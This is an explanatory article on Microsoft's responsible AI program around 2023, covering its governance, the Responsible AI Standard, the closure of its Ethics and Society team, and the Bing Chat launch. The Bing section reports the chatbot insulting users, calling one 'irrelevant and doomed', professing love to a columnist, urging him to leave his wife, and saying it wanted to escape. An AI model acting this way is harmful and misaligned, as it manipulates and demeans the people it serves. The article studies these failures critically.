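# Natasha Crampton's 2023 reflection on Microsoft's responsible AI program

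## What did Crampton's post say about how Microsoft governs AI?

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, published *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* on the company's On the Issues blog on 1 May 2023. The short post describes the people and rules behind "responsible AI", Microsoft's name for the steps it takes to make its AI systems follow its published AI principles. At the time, companies and governments were arguing about how to control generative AI, meaning systems that write text or make images on request. Microsoft had added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine that February.

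Crampton had spent part of the previous week at a summit on that question in San Francisco. According to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the meeting ran from 26 to 28 April and was meant to produce practical recommendations for researchers, companies and regulators. Crampton wrote that people there and at similar events kept asking her how Microsoft does responsible AI and how well placed the company was "to meet this moment". She promised to answer both questions, and spent most of the post on the first.

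Crampton ran the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's responsible AI policy, and reported to Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. She was the first person to hold her title. According to the UN Global Compact's speaker biography, *Natasha Crampton*, she had earlier been lead counsel to the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on responsible AI. Her post therefore describes a program she was in charge of, and most of the documents that add detail also come from Microsoft.

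By 2023 the program was about six years old. Smith had given its dates that February in Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023). In 2017 the company launched Aether, a committee that helped write the six AI principles Microsoft adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In 2019 Microsoft created the Office and issued its first Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that turn the principles into instructions for engineers.

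Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tried out that first Standard. They sometimes struggled with its open-ended wording and asked for concrete requirements, Crampton wrote in January 2021 in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021). A working group of more than 30 scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote the second version, according to Microsoft's reference guide. Microsoft made it public in June 2022, and it was still in force when Crampton encouraged other organizations to draw on it.

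### Leadership: the Responsible AI Council

The first of Crampton's three essentials is leadership that takes part in the work. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had backed the creation of a Responsible AI Council to oversee the program, and Smith co-chaired it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council brought together the research, policy and engineering teams that work on responsible AI, including Aether and the Office, and senior business managers, who were accountable for implementation.

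Crampton called the meetings challenging and refreshing. She wrote that they were regular, but not how often they took place, what the Council had decided, or whether it could hold a product back. Other documents give some of the missing detail. On an undated training page, Microsoft says that the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases, with Aether in an advisory role. In *Governing AI*, a report from later in May 2023, Microsoft says that the board's environmental, social and public policy committee sits above the Council and oversees the program.

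Scott sets the company's technology vision, so having him as co-chair gave engineers a reason to take the Council seriously, and Crampton presented the joint chairmanship as a signal of commitment. But it also put one of the executives most responsible for Microsoft's AI push in charge of restraining it. The board committee could in principle act as a check on that, but Crampton did not mention it.

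### Governance: a hub, spokes and part-time advisers

Crampton's second essential is a structure that reaches into product teams and rules that engineers can apply. She argued that a single team or profession was never going to be enough. That argument bears on Microsoft's closing of its Ethics and Society team that March.

Microsoft spread responsibility for AI across the company as it had already done for privacy, security and accessibility. Crampton's 2021 post called this arrangement hub-and-spoke. The hub sets one standard for the whole company, and in 2021 it consisted of Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and an engineering group that built tools for applying the rules. The spokes are people inside the businesses. By 2023 each core business group had senior leaders in charge of responsible AI, and under them was a large network of "champions", employees who help their own teams apply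 the rules.

According to Microsoft's training page, managers nominate the champions, who explain the principles to colleagues, help them follow the required practices, warn leaders about possible harms and escalate difficult cases. They do this on top of a full-time job, and their task is to inform decision-makers "instead of policing".

Champions give the program wider reach, since no central office could sit in on every product, and a champion who knows the code and the customers will notice things that a lawyer at headquarters would miss. But champions are less independent, because they work for the same managers who want the product out, and nothing on the training page gives them a veto over a launch. According to a later Microsoft account, *Responsible AI*, champions also review their colleagues' impact assessments, which gives them somewhat more influence than an adviser.

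### People: nearly 350 staff and a promise

The third essential is investment in people. Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the rest, it was a core part of a wider job in policy, engineering, research, sales or another function.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Crampton wrote that the total had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier figure, and she didn't say whether the champions count toward the 350. In a 2021 post, she wrote that more than 145,000 employees took the mandatory introductory course in 2020. By that count, the company had roughly one full-time specialist for every 1,100 trained employees.

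Crampton conceded that Microsoft needed to invest more in responsible AI. She wrote that the company would hire "new and diverse talent", move more existing staff onto the work full time and train others, and that she had commitments from the leadership to do so. The trade press article *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (Mackie, 2023) led with the hiring. Crampton set no targets, and the only timing she gave was that Microsoft would share more about its progress "in the coming months".

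### One product under the Standard

Crampton recommended the Standard without explaining what it requires engineers to do. The Standard (Microsoft, 2022) has 17 goals grouped under the six principles, and most are divided into numbered requirements. An example from Microsoft's Impact Assessment Guide (2022) makes these requirements easier to follow. It describes an imaginary hospital system called HEROS, which predicts how long each patient will stay so that staff can allocate beds and administrators can schedule nurses. In the example, developers trained HEROS on one hospital's records.

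The work starts with an Impact Assessment, a long form that the team fills in while it is still defining the product. In the template from Microsoft (2022), the team names its reviewers, gives its planned release dates, describes the system in plain language and lists its intended uses. The HEROS team brainstorms everything that somebody might do with the system and sorts the results:

- Allocating beds and scheduling shifts are intended uses.
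- Hospital staff might refuse patients treatment when the system predicts a full ward, and insurers might deny claims on the strength of its predictions. The team is not designing or testing for either, so it records both as unsupported.
- Hacking the system to change nurses' shifts is misuse.

For each intended use, the team then lists the people affected and the benefits and harms to each. It lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately because the model is likely to predict emergency stays less accurately. A scheduled patient benefits from knowing when to arrange childcare, but is harmed if the system automatically assigns beds based on a wrong prediction.

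In one of the guide's examples of harm, patients from low-income backgrounds may have a history of short hospital stays for financial reasons. A model trained on those records may predict short stays for them again, even when they are seriously ill. The team records this harm, matches it to the Standard's goal on the fair allocation of resources, and proposes to compare the system's results for this group with those for others and change the design if they differ. The reviewers must approve the finished form before development starts, and the team must revisit it every year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

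Some products also go through a second review, for Sensitive Uses. A system qualifies if its use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, including access to healthcare, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. In the guide's example, the HEROS team decides that all of its system's uses qualify and reports the system to the Office. The example ends before the Office reaches a decision.

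*Governing AI* describes the procedure in more detail. Specialists from the Office go through the assessment with the developers and their champion, consult experts elsewhere in the company, and refer especially novel or high-impact cases to a panel. Finally, they set requirements specific to that project, in addition to those in the Standard.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a real case in which a law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up prison check-in, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. An employee reported all three uses. A working group of the Aether Committee judged the roadside use premature because the technology could not yet prevent its mistakes from causing harm, and Microsoft declined to support it. The company agreed to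 a trial of the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system and the customer trained its staff.

The HEROS team now has to meet every goal that applies to its system. It can skip the goal of telling people they are dealing with an AI, since HEROS does not pose as a human. Most of the other goals involve similar steps. The team writes down how it will measure success, sets its own pass marks (called "Responsible Release Criteria" in the Standard), runs the tests and documents the results.

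| Goal | What the HEROS team would have to produce | What follows if the system falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fit for purpose | Evidence that the predictions help staff to allocate beds, with targets for performance and types of error | Drop the use from customer materials and warn customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system |
| Human oversight | A test of whether staff can understand and override the system in realistic conditions | A plan, made with the reviewers and the Office, for managing the gap until the team can close it |
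| Fair allocation | A maximum acceptable difference between groups in how often they get beds, and the measured difference | Rework the design, document what explains any remaining difference, and publish it for customers |
| Reliability and safety | Acceptable error rates, and the conditions in which they should hold | Try to fix the fault; if the criteria remain out of reach, reassess the intended uses and update the documents |

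Nothing in the right-hand column automatically bars a release. Suppose the team sets five percentage points as the largest acceptable difference between low-income patients and others, and measures eight. The team must go back to the design. If a difference remains, it must explain the difference and tell customers about it, but the wording of the goal doesn't then forbid a launch.

The Office reviews the results and decides how to proceed in one situation, when a sensitive use calls for stricter quality control than the product's ordinary uses and the system cannot meet the criteria. It could also add a condition on release to the requirements that follow a Sensitive Uses review. Otherwise, the strictest requirement for approval in the text comes at the start of the process, when the team needs its reviewers' approval before it can begin development.

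There is a case for building the rules this way, since a hospital system and a spelling checker cannot be held to the same standard, and teams that faced an absolute bar would be tempted to set it low. But the people who choose the criteria, run the tests and draft the plan for what to do if a system falls short are largely the people who have to meet a launch date. Much therefore depends on how strict the reviewers are, which can't be determined from the text. Microsoft's internal procedures may also be stricter than the public version, from which the company removed internal links and references.

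The team must also prepare for problems after release. Its file must include a rollback plan that states how long it would take to withdraw HEROS everywhere, a way to turn off individual features, and a routine for monitoring the system and handling complaints.

### What Crampton left out

The post is a fair outline of how Microsoft does responsible AI, but on how well placed the company was, it offers only a headcount and a promise. Crampton reported structures, staff numbers and published documents, including material for users of the new Bing. She described no setback apart from the closing of the Ethics and Society team. She also did not say how many reviews the Office had carried out, or name a product that the rules had changed, delayed or stopped.

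Microsoft had published material of this kind before. In 2021 Crampton reported more than 200 reviews of sensitive uses since July 2019, and recalled that the company had turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. In the post launching the second Standard, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its own testing of speech-to-text technology before release had not allowed for how differently people speak. An academic study in 2020 had found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft also announced in the post that it was retiring features of its face-analysis service that were supposed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age.

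Within weeks of Crampton's post, Microsoft's *Governing AI* gave a newer total of more than 600 reviews between July 2019 and May 2023, almost 150 of them since July 2022. The recent rate is about 14 a month, compared with about 11 a month up to January 2021. That is a modest rise, given that Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its products at the time. The report repeats the California police department case as its example of a refusal and doesn't give the number of other refusals.

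## What did the post admit had not worked, and why did Microsoft close its Ethics and Society team?

Crampton devoted one sentence of her post to something that had not worked. She wrote that Microsoft had learned over the life of its program that a single team or discipline in charge of ethical AI "was not going to meet our objectives". She did not say which objectives she meant, or name a product that had turned out worse because one group was doing the work.

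The Ethics and Society team had helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. Crampton wrote that in 2022 Microsoft invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives its customers access to OpenAI models such as GPT-4, and moved some Ethics and Society specialists into user research and design teams. It then wound down the rest of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people. Crampton called this a hard decision and said the company had based it on experience of which structures work best.

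Her general lesson doesn't fully explain the closure. Ethics and Society was never Microsoft's only team for this work, since Aether and the Office of Responsible AI existed alongside it. It also covered several disciplines, employing user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists, according to *Responsible Innovation*, an article on Microsoft's design site. If one team is not enough, a company has a reason to add people elsewhere, but it needs another reason to close a team it already has. The reason Crampton implied was that the specialists would do more good inside product teams.

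### What the team heard from its vice president

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a newsletter report from March 2023, gives a longer history of the Ethics and Society team. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft cut it to roughly seven in an October 2022 reorganization. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, then met with the team, and Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting.

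Montgomery said Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella were putting "very very high" pressure on managers to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, much of the team would move to other parts of the organization. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying the team had always been concerned with the harm the company did to society. He declined because the pressures had not changed, but he told the staff that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. Product teams would do more of the work, and the central hub would hand over some of its responsibilities.

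On 6 March 2023 the remaining staff learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The decision was part of company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people, which Crampton did not mention.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Microsoft transferred people out of the team in 2022, about seven stayed, and the company later closed what remained. But Crampton's post doesn't mention that the team had once been about four times as large.

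Crampton explained the change in terms of effective structures, while Montgomery talked about speed. Both could be true, because a manager in a hurry to put OpenAI's models into products has good reason to want specialists working on those products. Montgomery's remarks are better evidence of why the October reorganization happened, because he was talking privately to the people affected, months before there was any bad press to answer. They are weaker evidence about the March layoffs, when Microsoft was cutting jobs across the company. Meyer's Fortune article, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), pointed out that roles that look redundant are an obvious target in a layoff.

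Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. Platformer reported that the company had put $11 billion into OpenAI and had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

The recording also complicates Crampton's account of leadership. Nadella had backed the Responsible AI Council and Scott co-chaired it, yet Montgomery said the pressure to ship came from both men. Executives can want to ship products both quickly and safely, but Montgomery attributed the team's breakup to the need for speed.

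### What the team did

A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how they applied. The Ethics and Society team explained the principles to them and wrote rules where none existed. By 2023, the second Responsible AI Standard had made the principles easier to apply, but product teams still had to work out for themselves what could go wrong.

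One of the team's tools for this was a card game called Judgment Call. According to Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, players choose a product and list the people it affects directly, those it affects indirectly and those it excludes. They then draw cards that give them a rating, one of these stakeholders and an ethical principle. According to Civic Tech Guide's *Judgment Call*, each player writes a review of the product from that stakeholder's point of view and describes the harm it could do.

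For HEROS, the imaginary hospital system in Microsoft's guide, a player who drew a low rating, an emergency patient and fairness might write an angry review about losing a bed to someone whose stay was easier to predict. Someone has to think of that harm before a team can record it on the Impact Assessment form.

In 2022 the team also wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn written prompts into pictures. In tests, prompts with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, had produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The researchers warned that this could hurt artists and people with a financial stake in their work, and that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand.

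The researchers also considered it ethically suspect that OpenAI had changed its terms that year to give users full ownership of the images they made, even when an image replicated someone else's work. They thought it likely that few artists had agreed to the use of their work as training data. In February 2023 Getty Images made a related complaint in a lawsuit against a different company, Stability AI, alleging that it had used more than 12 million Getty images without permission.

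The memo proposed several remedies, including blocking users from entering the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the same month it cut the team to about seven people. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team.

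These statements are compatible, since Microsoft may have made some other change. Platformer didn't describe the modifications, so it is hard to judge whether they helped a living painter whose style users could copy.

In this episode, the team found a serious problem before launch and suggested practical fixes, but nothing in Platformer's report suggests that it could delay the product until Microsoft adopted them. As far as anyone has reported, Microsoft lost a source of advice when it closed the team, not a group that could block a launch.

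### Seven posts out of 129

The closure was minor by headcount, since seven posts are about 5% of the 129 people who, by Crampton's count, worked on responsible AI full time. That figure doesn't show whether anyone else still had the job of sitting down with designers and going through a product with them. Microsoft could have lost all of that work if the seven were the last people whose job it was, or very little if their former colleagues were still doing it in the design teams they had joined.

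The comparison also leaves out that the team had already shrunk, and it uses a total that Crampton gave after the closure. Crampton did not say whether designers kept using exercises like Judgment Call after March 2023 or who, if anyone, wrote the next memo like the one on Image Creator, though this information would be more useful than the comparison. Employees told Platformer that the closure left no dedicated team to connect the principles with product design, and one said that Microsoft had exposed both the business and "human beings" to risk.

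### Embedded specialists or a separate team?

Research suggesting that separate teams tend to have little power gives some support to Crampton's case for embedding. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, around the time of Crampton's post. One interviewee had been on a team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. Staff like these could usually measure a problem but had much less say in whether anyone fixed it.

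Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar problems in 25 interviews, most of them with current or former AI ethics workers. Product teams often consulted these specialists only at the end of development, when any large change would delay the launch. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny and drawn from personal contacts, but it illustrates the risk of isolation that Crampton wanted to avoid. Specialists who sit in a product team are already known to their colleagues there and hear about plans early.

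However, moving a specialist into a product team does not give that person more authority. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that product managers controlled the time and resources, and that companies rewarded staff for launches and for hitting numerical targets. Asking for a delay therefore puts colleagues' goals at risk, and perhaps the specialist's career as well.

Formal rules don't necessarily solve this. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a high-priority product three months before launch, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, and hearing, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The same scientist expected product teams to choose a superficial fix "9 times out of 10" when the responsible AI specialists were not involved.

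Any reorganization also has a downside. Much of the work in both studies depended on personal relationships, and Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganizations broke them up. One intern had three bosses in three months. The people who left Ethics and Society may have joined teams where they could do more, but they probably had to rebuild some of their influence.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that when she visited Microsoft several years earlier, it had spread ethical principles across the organization. She thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team. Duri Long, who studies how people interact with AI at Northwestern University, said in Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* that dedicated ethics teams are vital to developing any technology responsibly.

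Microsoft kept a central office, the Office of Responsible AI, and a spokesperson told Meyer that the company had increased its scale and scope. Bryson's concern is therefore strongest if that office did not take on the hands-on work with designers.

The two models are partly compatible. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations and held a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. The interviewees hoped that responsibility would one day be part of all product work, and most of them imagined mandatory reviews before the release of new features. Several workshop groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, and wanted nobody to be able to overrule a decision to stop work. A company could use both models by having specialists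 in the product team catch problems while they were still easy to fix and having someone with no launch date to meet decide whether the result was good enough.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues spoke to worked at companies with a similar process, which required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval for any "sensitive use." The companies are anonymous in the study, but the procedure closely resembles Microsoft's. Most of the interviewees whose companies used it viewed it favorably. The review process is a better defense of Microsoft's program than embedding alone, provided the reviewers are willing to refuse approval.

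Later research suggests that teams like Ethics and Society, which had employed designers and user researchers, remained vulnerable. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The review found that responsible AI had become a more established profession, with dedicated roles and routines, but more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave it lower priority than other AI development. Design, user-facing and policy roles were especially scarce and often insecure.

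None of this research can show which structure leads to safer products. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what staff said about their own workplaces. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Microsoft with Google, OpenAI and Meta, and argues that competition can reduce the influence of ethical oversight while the formal structures stay in place. That would fit Montgomery's remarks, but Frimpong used only public documents and reports, so could not observe how the companies made their decisions.

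### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said legal risk was one of the few things that reliably influenced product teams. One said a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. On 1 May 2023, the day Crampton's post appeared, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave companies a legal reason to keep their ethics staff.

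Most of the FTC post is about chatbots and other generative AI tools that could steer people into harmful decisions about money, health or work. Near the end, the FTC staff wrote that this was perhaps not the best time to remove AI ethics staff. They said such cuts "might not be a good look" if the agency investigated a company that wanted to prove it had assessed risks properly.

In the FTC post, staff warned about how the agency might view layoffs of AI ethics staff when judging whether a company had treated consumers unfairly. The post did not forbid such layoffs or name Microsoft. Nextgov's *FTC Issues Warning About Generative AI Misuse* linked the warning to Microsoft, citing reports from March that Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter had laid off AI ethics staff.

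The FTC staff also said that risk assessments that cover foreseeable later uses, training for staff and contractors, and monitoring of products after release would look better. Microsoft could have pointed to its Standard and its mandatory training course on these points. The Image Creator memo would have been harder to explain, because an investigator could have asked what the company changed before launch and why it then closed the team that had raised the problem.

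## What went wrong with Bing Chat, and did Microsoft's safeguards catch it?

Crampton's post mentions the new Bing once, near the end, as a product for which Microsoft had written transparency documents. She published the post almost twelve weeks after the chatbot's launch. By then the chatbot had insulted users and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him, and Microsoft had limited the length of conversations. Crampton mentioned none of this, so readers who wanted to know how the responsible AI program had handled Bing had to rely on interviews, press reports and later documents.

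### From the first tests to the five-turn limit

In an early 2023 interview, Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, Crampton said the company had received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022. Microsoft immediately had testers probe "the raw model" to learn what it could and couldn't do. Their findings helped the company plan safeguards for combining the model with web search. By November, she said, Microsoft had worked out how to measure hallucinations, the false statements a model generates.

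On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, reported a different kind of problem on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta wrote that a chatbot called Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia, according to Mollman (2023) in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". A second user, who had access from December to early January, posted a reply in which the bot called itself rational and the user stubborn and gullible, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*.

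Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. Some of the first problems found were factual errors. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, reported that Microsoft's demonstration had shown wrong figures from an earnings report by the retailer Gap.

The following week, users called the chatbot's replies rude, passive-aggressive and "unhinged", according to *Microsoft thinks its increasingly disturbing A.I. projects ...* (Bove, 2023). When one tester pointed out an obvious mistake, the chatbot told them they had "not been a good user". Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had the conversation that drew the most attention. It lasted two hours, according to an earlier Fortune article (Mollman, 2023). The chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search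 engine, and that he should leave his wife because it loved him. The transcript appeared on 16 February.

Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. It soon announced that it was raising the limit, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The chatbot also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft then needed several months of work before people could have long conversations without outbursts, Dixit (2023) reported that June in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The chatbot still often gave wrong answers.

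Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's corporate vice president of search and AI, gave the company's explanation on 21 February. He wrote that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model," making its answers less accurate or giving them a tone Microsoft had not intended. The chatbot used the recent conversation to produce its next reply, so once an exchange had turned hostile or romantic, the model had more and more hostile or romantic text to continue from.

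Conversation length probably doesn't fully explain the chatbot's behavior. It turned rude to Gupta over a comparison with another robot, and it told a tester he had "not been a good user" after he corrected a mistake. Some users also provoked it. Windows Central noted that Gupta had sworn at the bot. A cap on turns doesn't stop a quarrel from starting, though it gives one less time to develop.

### What the safeguards were designed to catch

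On 17 February, the day after Roose's transcript appeared, Crampton said in a statement that Microsoft considered responsible AI from the earliest stages of design, so safeguards were "baked into the system being built, not bolted on at the end". In her interview with Microsoft, she described the main safeguard against hallucinations, which was to ground Bing's answers in high-ranking web pages from its search results. The chatbot linked to these pages so that users could read more.

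Grounding is a sensible defense against false answers. A model without a source can state an invented figure as confidently as a real one, so it helps to give it the right page to copy from. The Gap error shows that this isn't enough, because the company's earnings report had the right numbers and the chatbot still got them wrong.

Grounding does much less to prevent hostility. "You are irrelevant and doomed" is not a factual claim that a web page could support or contradict. Crampton also counted recent chat history among the sources that could ground a reply, along with search results and Bing's own fact-checked information. Using chat history makes sense for follow-up questions, but in a conversation that had already gone wrong, a reply could fit its sources and still be disturbing.

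Microsoft had tested for more than false answers. In a document prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had begun by working with OpenAI on extensive red teaming of the model, in which testers attacked it to find faults. Microsoft then ran many more rounds on the chatbot itself before the preview. Other testers used the chatbot as ordinary people would. Microsoft also developed ways to measure harmful content and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a system to ignore its rules. It filtered the output and gave the model standing instructions on how to behave.

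So either the testers missed the hostile behavior, or they found it and Microsoft launched anyway. If they missed it, one reason may be that they rarely talked to the chatbot for long enough. In two hours, a tester can try far more things in many short conversations than in a single long one like Roose's. This is a guess, since Microsoft's account doesn't give the length of the test conversations. The company lists the limit on turns among its steps to manage risk, as a way to reduce "conversational drift", but doesn't mention that it introduced the limit after users had found the problem.

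Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". A spokesperson similarly told Bove that Microsoft had announced a preview, expected mistakes and needed users' feedback to find them. In ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*, the company described the first week as a learning experience and pointed out that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. But one in ten therefore had 15 or more, which is a lot for a search engine.

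The preview defense has some merit. Microsoft limited access to Bing Chat, the problem surfaced within days, and the company acted quickly. Crampton said more in her interview than she wrote in May. She said Microsoft had planned a gradual release because it expected new challenges, and that it had added safeguards in response to what early users found. The defense is much weaker, though, if an earlier trial had already found the same problem.

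### The warning from India

Gary Marcus, a scientist and a critic of current AI, argued that Microsoft had been warned. His timeline in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (Marcus, 2023) included the publication of the Responsible AI Standard and the launch of Bing Chat, and ended with Gupta's complaint. He wrote that he had at first thought the complaint was a hoax.

Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, described how the Microsoft representative who answered the complaint on the forum did not understand it and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".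 He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

If Parakhin's account is right, Microsoft did not knowingly release a hostile chatbot, but its program still failed. The Standard requires teams to have a routine for handling complaints after release. About eleven weeks before the launch, a user described the fault on Microsoft's own website, with examples, but nobody seems to have passed the complaint to anyone who could act on it. Scott's point about the lab is also weaker, because the Indian trial took place outside it.

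Mollman noted that Fortune could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, although they resembled what Roose and others saw. A company of Microsoft's size can easily miss a few forum posts. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for that, but thought they should have known that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Tay, a Twitter chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline less than 24 hours after its release. Scott said in February 2023 that Tay had convinced the company it had to solve such problems.

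It also matters which chatbot Gupta was using. Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If Gupta was using that system, Microsoft had some reason to expect a newer model to behave differently. But if it was an early version of the new Bing, Microsoft had already seen almost exactly what would go wrong in February.

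### OpenAI's advice and Microsoft's principles

OpenAI may have warned Microsoft too. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to Dixit's summary. OpenAI specifically warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' summary, *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

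Users then ran into both problems. If the report is right, OpenAI, which built the model, had foreseen the risk, so it is hard to argue that only public use could have revealed it. But the Journal also described tension between the two companies, whose chatbots competed for the same users, so anyone at OpenAI who talked about the warning had some reason to make Microsoft look careless.

Some critics argued that the launch broke Microsoft's own principles. The Decoder compared it with an essay published days earlier, in which Brad Smith wrote that AI needed a well-prepared society and clear guidelines. Neither the preparation nor the guidelines existed, but hardly any company could have released a chatbot in 2023 by that standard. The Decoder also gave the opposing view that AI can only benefit society if companies develop it together with the public.

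Matsakis's more specific criticism was that Microsoft, which lists transparency among its six principles, had not initially disclosed that it had tested its chatbot in India or what it had learned there. This criticism is stronger because Microsoft could have published the results of a trial without waiting for society or new laws.

In his essay, Smith wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms, built tools to measure them and worked on ways to reduce the risks. A product can still fail in public after all that work. As the HEROS example shows, the Standard lets teams set their own pass marks and rarely forbids a release outright, so Bing Chat may have complied with every rule. An outsider would need to know what pass marks Microsoft had set for hostile replies and long conversations to judge whether it did, and Microsoft's account of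 the launch in the summit document doesn't include any.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the Indian test

Bing Chat's model was also subject to review by Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which Crampton did not mention in her post. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of the finished product. The company wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through the joint process.

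In June 2024 a New York Times report, also published in the NZ Herald, raised doubts about how well the process had worked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider release after learning of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users.

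Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

At that point the claim rested on one man's partly second-hand account and had been flatly denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) called it Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, but noted that confidentiality agreements might have kept employees from saying more. Others have since given similar accounts. That August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, told California's leaders that the early deployment of GPT-4 in India had violated OpenAI's safety procedures. They listed the Bing chatbot's threats as a separate incident.

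In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described the unapproved test in a book about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The test was the first time GPT-4 had left OpenAI's controlled environment, according to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025). One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about it from an employee after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

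Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in the New Yorker in April 2026. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, they wrote that Microsoft gave users in India an early version of ChatGPT before completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told them the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

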